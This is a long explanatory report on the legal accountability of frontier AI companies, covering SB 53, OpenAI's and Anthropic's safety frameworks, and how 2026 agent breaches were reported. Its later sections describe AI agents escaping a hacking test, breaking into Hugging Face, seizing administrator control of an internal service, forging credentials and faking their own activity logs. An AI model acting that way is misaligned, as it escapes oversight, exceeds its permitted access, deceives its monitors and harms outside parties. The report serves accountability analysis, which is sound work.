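# Are frontier AI companies bound by law? Accountability to governments, courts and regulators

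## What it means for a company to be bound by law

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, with Microsoft and Amazon close behind. All of them are subject to ordinary law and to a few statutes written for AI. Whether they treat those laws as binding is a separate question from what the laws require.

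Breakouts by AI agents made the question urgent in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a security test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI firms disclosed other breakouts, often weeks or months late. On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the attacks, and so asked a court to decide whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do.

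### Accountability

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost any good quality, from honesty to good management. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, so that an outsider can check whether an actor is accountable. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, regulator, parliament, auditor or even a journalist.

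Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included them because he thought the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He chose the word "consequences", which is broader than "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot fine anyone but may still secure redress.

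This definition distinguishes accountability from transparency, legal liability and good intentions. A company that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it is accountable for the report only if a particular body can question it and act on the answers. Legal liability, the duty to pay or make good after a breach, imposes consequences but does not necessarily require an explanation, since a company can settle a lawsuit without ever saying what it did. Good intentions provide neither consequences nor an explanation. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths in which ChatGPT had allegedly played a part, and the chair of its board, Bret Taylor, replied that "Safety is our highest priority", according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). His statement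 may well be true, but it does not give anyone the power to check it.

Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and not all of his reasoning applies to companies. One of his grounds for accountability is that voters delegate power to officials and need to watch how they use it, but voters delegated no power to OpenAI. His other grounds, that accountability restrains concentrated power and forces organisations to learn from their errors, fit a large AI developer better. AI researchers have adopted the same structure. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) divides accountability into information, discussion and sanction. *LAAF* (2026), which reviews research on accountability for applications built on language models, found that studies which define the term converge on the relation between actor and forum, and that they address enforcement and redress least often.

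The definition raises two practical difficulties. The first is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people take part in a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for it. An AI agent makes this worse, because there may be no employee who chose the act that did the harm. Courts and regulators often deal with the problem by holding the organisation itself to account. The second difficulty is the problem of many eyes. A frontier AI company may have to answer to a state attorney general, a European regulator and a copyright court over the same model. Each applies its own standard, so satisfying one does little to satisfy the others.

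### Accepting a rule and predicting a penalty

A forum with real powers can make a company comply even if the company does not regard the rule itself as a reason to act. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in response to earlier theorists who had explained law through sanctions. Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, had analysed law from the standpoint of a "bad man" who wants only to avoid punishment. Hart objected that this leaves out everyone who follows a rule because it is the rule, and he called their attitude the internal point of view. Pomona College's *Hart's Criticisms of Austin and the Realists* illustrates the difference with two drivers who both stop at a stop sign, one because the sign requires it and the other because drivers who ignore signs often get punished.

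According to Scott Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), people who accept a rule in Hart's sense intend to conform to it, criticise those who do not, regard such criticism as legitimate, and express it in words such as "ought" and "wrong". They need not approve of the rule morally. Hart allowed that people may accept even rules they find objectionable, out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. So a company can think a statute foolish and still accept it as binding.

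A company can accept the law in Hart's sense even if its lawyers and engineers disagree with each other, because acceptance is a standing disposition that shows in conduct, and companies have standing policies. Hart thought a legal system needs at least its officials to accept its rules, but not everyone subject to them. A state can therefore tolerate some companies that obey only to avoid penalties. But policing them is expensive, especially when they alone hold the records of what their models did.

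The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an essay from 1968, built a theory on the bad man's reasoning. He assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere, and he meant this to cover white-collar crime as well as burglary. For a company facing a regulation, the idea reduces to a simple rule. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the authorities catch a breach, and *F* the penalty. A company that only predicts penalties complies when

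*C* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose a rule requires a safety test that costs $10 million, and the penalty for skipping it is $50 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $5 million, and a company that decides by predicting penalties skips the test. If more inspections raise the chance to 30 per cent, the expected penalty is $15 million, and the company runs the test. At 20 per cent, the expected penalty equals the cost of the test. A company that accepts the rule runs the test whatever the chance of getting caught.

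The formula is simpler than Becker's model, which uses expected utility and so allows for a company that gives a large loss more weight than its expected value. *F* also has to include losses beyond the fine, such as customers leaving or a court ordering the company to change its practices or give up profits. California is seeking both kinds of order against OpenAI, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. Finally, *p* and *F* may be less interchangeable than multiplying them implies. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its size.

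### Four tests

At a 30 per cent chance of detection, the two companies in the example behave identically, so observers cannot tell them apart. Evidence about a company's attitude has to come from situations in which acceptance and prediction lead to different conduct. Outsiders can observe four such situations.

- Does the company comply when compliance is costly? The informative cases are those in which the expected penalty is smaller than the cost. Delaying a profitable release to finish a required assessment would count for a good deal; publishing a document that was already written would count for very little.
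- Does it report facts against its own interest? A company that only predicts penalties has reason to disclose what the authorities are about to learn anyway, so it matters who found out first. According to Hindustan Times, AI firms disclosed some agent breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. Delay can have an innocent cause, since working out what an agent did may take weeks.
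- Does it answer investigators fully? California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI met his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which takes the quotation from the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with his office and has published both its own technical report and an independent one. No court has tested the allegation. A company may also have lawful grounds to withhold a document, and then one should ask whether it states them so that a judge can rule on them.
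- Does it obey a rule while challenging it? A company that sues to overturn a reporting duty, and keeps filing reports until the court decides, treats the duty as binding. If a court suspends the rule in the meantime, there is nothing left to obey and the test does not apply.

A single breach is weak evidence that a company is not bound by law. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong in Massey Energy Co*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the volume of state and federal law makes full compliance impossible for most corporations. In the judgment it criticises, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative* (2011), a Delaware case about a coal-mining company, Leo Strine described managers "convinced" that they knew better than the authorities charged with enforcing mining law. He wrote this at a preliminary stage and made no final finding. Still, a company that breaches a rule by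 oversight and corrects the breach differs from one whose managers have decided that the regulator's judgement can be ignored.

Passing the tests is also limited evidence, because it does not show why a company follows the law. The tests can distinguish a company that follows the law as a policy from one that decides each time whether complying is worthwhile. But a company that expects to deal with the same regulators for decades might adopt that policy, and pass all four tests, out of calculated self-interest. Hart would not have objected to this motive, since he listed long-term self-interest among the reasons for accepting rules.

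### Complying, reading narrowly, contesting, ignoring

A company has other options between obeying the law and defying it. The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2001) described the most important of them in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, which is about tax. Some taxpayers comply, whether they pay willingly or under protest, and others hide their income, which is non-compliance. Those with good lawyers can instead use what she called creative compliance, rearranging their affairs to satisfy the words of a rule while defeating its purpose.

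In one of her examples, British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then began to pay in fine wine, which employees could also sell immediately for cash but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

Every step in that story was arguably legal. McBarnet argues that nobody can know whether such a scheme is lawful until a court has ruled on it, and that many schemes succeed because no authority ever contests them. Regulators have no easy remedy. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* observes that lawmakers who keep issuing narrow rules may remain behind the latest schemes, while broad standards inevitably cover conduct that they should not. Reading a rule narrowly is also sometimes just good legal work on an unclear text. It starts to become evasion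 when a company restructures its activities to escape a duty whose purpose plainly covers them, and relies on nobody asking about it.

McBarnet's categories do not include contesting a rule, which needs a separate category. A company contests a rule when it asks a court to strike it down or a legislature to amend it. This resembles accountability more than evasion, though people often treat it as contempt for the law. The company states its position openly to a body that can question it and rule against it, whereas evasion works only as long as no such examination takes place. Courts and legislatures exist partly to correct bad rules, and a company that loses there and then obeys has accepted the rule in Hart's sense while disapproving of it.

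One fair worry is that a very rich company can lobby until a rule suits it, or litigate for so long that the rule never takes practical effect. People can object strongly to such lobbying as a use of political power without calling it lawbreaking. Litigation is harder to judge from outside, and the best available evidence is how the company behaves while the case runs. If it disobeys a rule that is still in force, it is breaking the rule as well as contesting it.

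Ignoring a rule, finally, means breaching it without any claim of right that the company would defend before a judge.

### Where the obligations come from

Frontier AI companies have obligations of four kinds, and the means of enforcement differ a great deal.

- AI-specific statutes. The main ones are SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which the state's attorney general enforces, and the EU AI Act, whose rules for the most capable models fall to the European Commission's AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own published safety framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. On Becker's arithmetic, a company that looked only at the fine would never spend more than $1 million to avoid one violation, even if it were certain of getting caught.
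- General law, which includes consumer protection, copyright, pollution and computer crime. Attorneys general, regulators and prosecutors enforce it, and so do private claimants, such as authors who sue over copied books. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," Bonta told The San Francisco Standard in 2025. His suit against OpenAI relies on this kind of law: the Unfair Competition Law, a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, the claim that someone has unreasonably interfered with a right common to the public.
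- Negotiated agreements with officials. The officials who made the agreement enforce it, if need be in court. They usually obtain it because the company needs something from them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it could not restructure without facing the attorneys general of both states, as The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* explained.
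- Voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute, contract or court order obliges a company to keep. Nobody enforces them directly, though customers, employees and the press can make a broken promise embarrassing.

Companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the AI safety pledges they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, while Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60 per cent. The scores are based on what the companies had made public. The study also found that the pledges were often vague and that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor them. The companies therefore had no forum, in Bovens's sense, to which they had to answer for their pledges.

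A promise can acquire legal force later, however. SB 53 does this deliberately, by attaching fines to a safety framework that the company writes for itself. Consumer law can do it after the fact. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". Part of his case is that the company gave untrue assurances about strict controls on its testing. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If the court accepts the state's theory, companies will have to be able to show that their public descriptions of their safety practices are accurate.

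## California's frontier AI law in its first year

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener got through the California legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the auditor requirement among its proposed amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

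The experts outlined an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Wiener built SB 53 on this approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

The new bill lost some of its stricter provisions before it became law. An early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a yearly independent audit from 2030. Amendments then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed companies' assessments of internal risk from public view, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators also dropped a provision that let the attorney general update the law's key definitions by regulation, as Future of Privacy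 Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. Only the legislature can now change them, on the advice of the state's Department of Technology.

### What the statute requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

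Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

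The main duties are these:

- Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. A large developer must describe how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe its approach to outside assessors, but it need not hire any.
- Publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as intended uses. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card, the safety report that companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.
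- Send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A large developer does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.
- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management. For large developers this extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was also reasonable under the circumstances.

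Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the act protects some employees who report dangers. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but companies of any size must justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which may reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law without facing this penalty.

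The internal-use summaries concern the period when outsiders know least about a model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that companies often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Those six weeks could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which SB 53 does not require.

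### A rule the company writes for itself

The framework duty is unusual because the company decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what to do if a model has them. It publishes those decisions, and the statute then requires it to follow them. No official approves the framework first, and, as Delaney and colleagues note, the law sets no minimum standard for it.

This has a practical advantage, since the state does not have to write technical rules for a technology that may have changed by the time they take effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53 on these grounds. But this approach also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because the statute does not reward precision. A company can be penalized up to $1 million each time it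 breaks a precise promise, while a promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to break.

The published frameworks were already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study that noted the uncertainty over what counts as a violation, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and each score was supported with quotations. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

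*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company adopting the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore lies in things that at least one competitor has already promised to do, so the low scores don't simply reflect excessive expectations of a young industry. The paper also found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. The scores involve judgement, and they measure only what companies wrote down, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly. The omission of unwritten practices hardly matters for SB 53, because a company that departs from them does not breach its framework.

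The transparency duty leaves developers similar discretion. It covers "substantially modified" models, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. According to Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, users had access to that model for seven days before they could read its safety documentation.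 The inference is plausible, but it contradicts Google's statement and the higher score does not prove it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made a more direct accusation against OpenAI within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

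OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, the listed measures for "large-scale internal deployment" include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment here means a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

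There is little dispute about whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company monitored internal use asynchronously, reviewing the model's actions after they happened. It acknowledges that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that OpenAI's framework calls for. But OpenAI argued that the framework did not require the safeguards for this model. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated that ability, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

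The framework's wording supports The Midas Project's reading. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the cybersecurity entry, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. Another part of the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category, so on OpenAI's reading the separate requirement for cybersecurity adds almost nothing.

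OpenAI's reading does have some basis in the text. The risk column gives long-range autonomy as part of why such a model would be dangerous, and the safeguards could be read as applying only to models with that autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new text, had listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualified this with "probably".

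The factual part of OpenAI's defence looks weaker. OpenAI says it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The OpenAI system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on cyber tasks. This does not establish long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which requires completing something like a cyberattack without direction. But OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, while assuming that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not properly measure either. Under the second assumption, OpenAI did not have to apply the additional safeguards.

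A court would have to interpret the framework itself to resolve the ambiguity. The good-faith exception would not settle the matter, because it protects statements and the allegation is that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. A judge might still consider good faith in setting the penalty. The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had adopted to satisfy SB 53. Nolan's reporting has differed on whether OpenAI's commitments are binding. Her February article described the company's safety commitments as legally binding in California, while her July article on the Hugging Face breach called the framework a voluntary commitment.

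The attorney general has taken no publicly known action on the claim. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI's conduct looks more like a narrow reading of a rule than open defiance. It published its interpretation where critics could attack it, which a company relying on concealment would not do, but it did so only when it released the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company change its plan whenever it needs to. OpenAI could have amended the sentence in its plan before releasing the model.

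The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, the models had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Several specialists also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the threshold was vague, since it refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the threshold met, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Only after the breach, for a later model, Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that covers all agentic uses, including training, and can interrupt risky activity under way. This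 goes well beyond the after-the-fact review of February.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic avoided such a dispute by keeping its most detailed promises out of the document that SB 53 makes binding. When it endorsed the bill in 2025, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and other companies already did, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Under that policy, first published in 2023, the company had to add specified safeguards if a model reached a given capability level, or else pause.

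To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first major developer to set out its compliance plans, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says that the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and that much of it reflects practices the company has followed for years. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, calls the framework significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them.

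Two months later Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. The new version dropped the core commitment to pause if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Karnofsky was making a serious argument against unilateral pledges, but he was also admitting that this one would have been hard to keep.

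SB 53 has one provision that covers a company weakening its framework. It requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No one has to approve the change, the justification does not have to meet any standard, and the developer does not have to give notice before the change takes effect. A company can therefore lawfully lower its own standard as long as it publishes and justifies the change on time.

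Even that modest duty probably did not apply to version 3.0, because Anthropic's SB 53 framework is the other document. Anthropic did publish and defend the change. The changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

SB 53 does restrict what a developer can say about its voluntary policy. The law forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even outside the official framework. If Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it was not, the attorney general could sue over the claim, but could not use SB 53's framework duty to make the company follow the policy.

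### The penalty in proportion

Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter companies of this size, and cites annual revenue of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic. That figure is now out of date. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's revenue, scaled up to a full year, above $65 billion by the end of July. The number comes from a single source and is revenue, not profit, but it is good enough for a comparison of scale:

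- $65 billion ÷ 365 days = about $178 million a day
- $178 million ÷ 1,440 minutes = about $124,000 a minute
- $1 million ÷ $124,000 = about 8 minutes

The maximum penalty for one violation therefore equals about eight minutes of revenue. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would have equalled about 81 minutes. For a company just above the $500 million threshold for the "large" category, the $1 million maximum equals about seventeen and a half hours of revenue, a far larger share than for the biggest company.

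By Becker's arithmetic, even a short delay can cost more than the fine. If finishing a required safeguard delayed a release by one day, and the delay cost Anthropic 1 per cent of that day's revenue, complying would cost about $1.8 million. That is more than the maximum penalty, so complying would cost more than violating the law even if the state were certain to detect the breach and win.

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so the state might be able to count several in a single breach. If a court treated each day as a separate violation, a 30-day breach could bring a fine of up to $30 million, which is still about four hours of revenue. Other losses could be larger than the fine, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

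### What changed in 2026

One view is that, in its first year, SB 53 mostly required what the leading companies were already doing. The act's findings state that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. OpenAI and Anthropic were also publishing system cards, which satisfy the transparency duty, before the law existed. Their compliance with these parts of SB 53 is weak evidence that they treat the law as binding, because they had to change so little.

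On the other view, the law changed what happens when a company breaks its commitments. In February 2026 The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before that year it could only have accused the company of hypocrisy. OpenAI had to defend its reading of one sentence as a matter of legal compliance. Anthropic had expected this when it endorsed the bill, writing that the companies would now be "legally held to this standard".

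Anthropic's separate compliance document supports both views. It suggests that the company took the legal risk seriously, since it would have had little reason to write a second, more cautious framework for a law that nobody expected to matter. But the law then applied to the weaker of the company's two sets of promises. If other companies do the same, enforcement could become easier but achieve less.

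Ziosi and colleagues judge the law by a different standard, as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They regard it as a first step that needs to be followed by stronger assessment and incident reporting. Several contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES, which gives them inside knowledge but also a stake in the subject. If the aim is evidence, a year without fines is not necessarily a failure. But that aim requires the state to check what the companies tell it, and the public cannot yet see how far it has done so.

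No suit seeking a penalty under SB 53 appears to be on the public record. Bonta's November case against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. His office does not disclose investigations, and the companies' summaries to Cal OES are confidential, so enforcement work may have taken place out of public view. From 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect, Cal OES must produce anonymised reports on critical safety incidents.

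## How the 2026 agent breaches were reported to governments

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent event that might have triggered this duty. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on them left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for help with the test. California's officials concluded that the law did not require a report. Governments therefore relied largely on what companies chose to tell them about this breach and similar ones at other companies.

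### From the intrusion to the published reports

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August supplies most of the chronology.

- 11 to 13 July: The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which its own staff had detected and stopped. OpenAI had not yet connected it with its tests.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
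- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators found evidence linking that activity to the intrusion, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

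OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' intrusion on the day staff connected the two, and told the public the next day, but most of the delay came before they made that connection. OpenAI's report says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, both without permission. On 27 June another alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the same service. OpenAI took it offline, reported a flaw to the software's vendor on 6 July, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later.

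Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It adds in a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may be so, but other staff had identified the message board on 27 June, and the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

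OpenAI's account of what it knew has had little outside scrutiny. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only a short period. Fortune reports that this was 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says it was the 18 days from 26 June. Neither period includes May. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their analysis provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but it is not enough to establish when OpenAI should have raised the alarm.

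### Three kinds of incident that require serious harm

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text of the act as signed, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. A developer must report any of them to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four require an injury or enormous losses:

- Access to model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Unauthorised access to them, or altering or stealing them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The published accounts of the Hugging Face breach describe no injury, so this kind does not apply.
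- Catastrophic harm. The act calls this "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies. The agents' conduct fits the definition, since it includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. The damage does not. OpenAI reports that the agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. The act counts intangible property, so stolen data could add to the total, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a loss of $1 billion.
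- Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the words. The breach still fails this definition, because nobody was hurt.

According to the commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill limited the reporting categories for loss of control and access to weights to cases involving death or bodily injury. Without that condition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the breach as a loss of control. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047 would have covered the breach too. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so.

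SB 53 also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's account of the breach gives no sign of such a risk. The deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts only once it has caused an injury. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and gains control of a hospital's computers, and the developer notices before any patient is harmed. Although the danger is imminent, the 24-hour deadline would not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

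### A model that deceives its developer

The remaining kind of incident requires no injury and is much harder to rule out. It occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

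Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Staff rely on such logs to see what a program has done, so faking them looks like deception aimed at monitoring. Much of the agents' other conduct is less clearly deceptive. An agent that gets round a network restriction has subverted a control, but it has not necessarily deceived anyone. The agents also forged credentials, which fooled a computer system, but the act does not specify whether fooling the developer's system counts as a technique "against the frontier developer". Purpose also matters, because if an agent faked a log to get a better test score, and not to hide from OpenAI's staff, a lawyer could argue that it did not do so to subvert monitoring.

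California's AI law excludes an evaluation from the reporting duty only if it was designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test measured whether models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and says the test was supposed to run in isolation from the internet. Journalists have described the exclusion too broadly. KQED wrote in July, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local wrote that the reporting duty covers incidents outside an evaluation.

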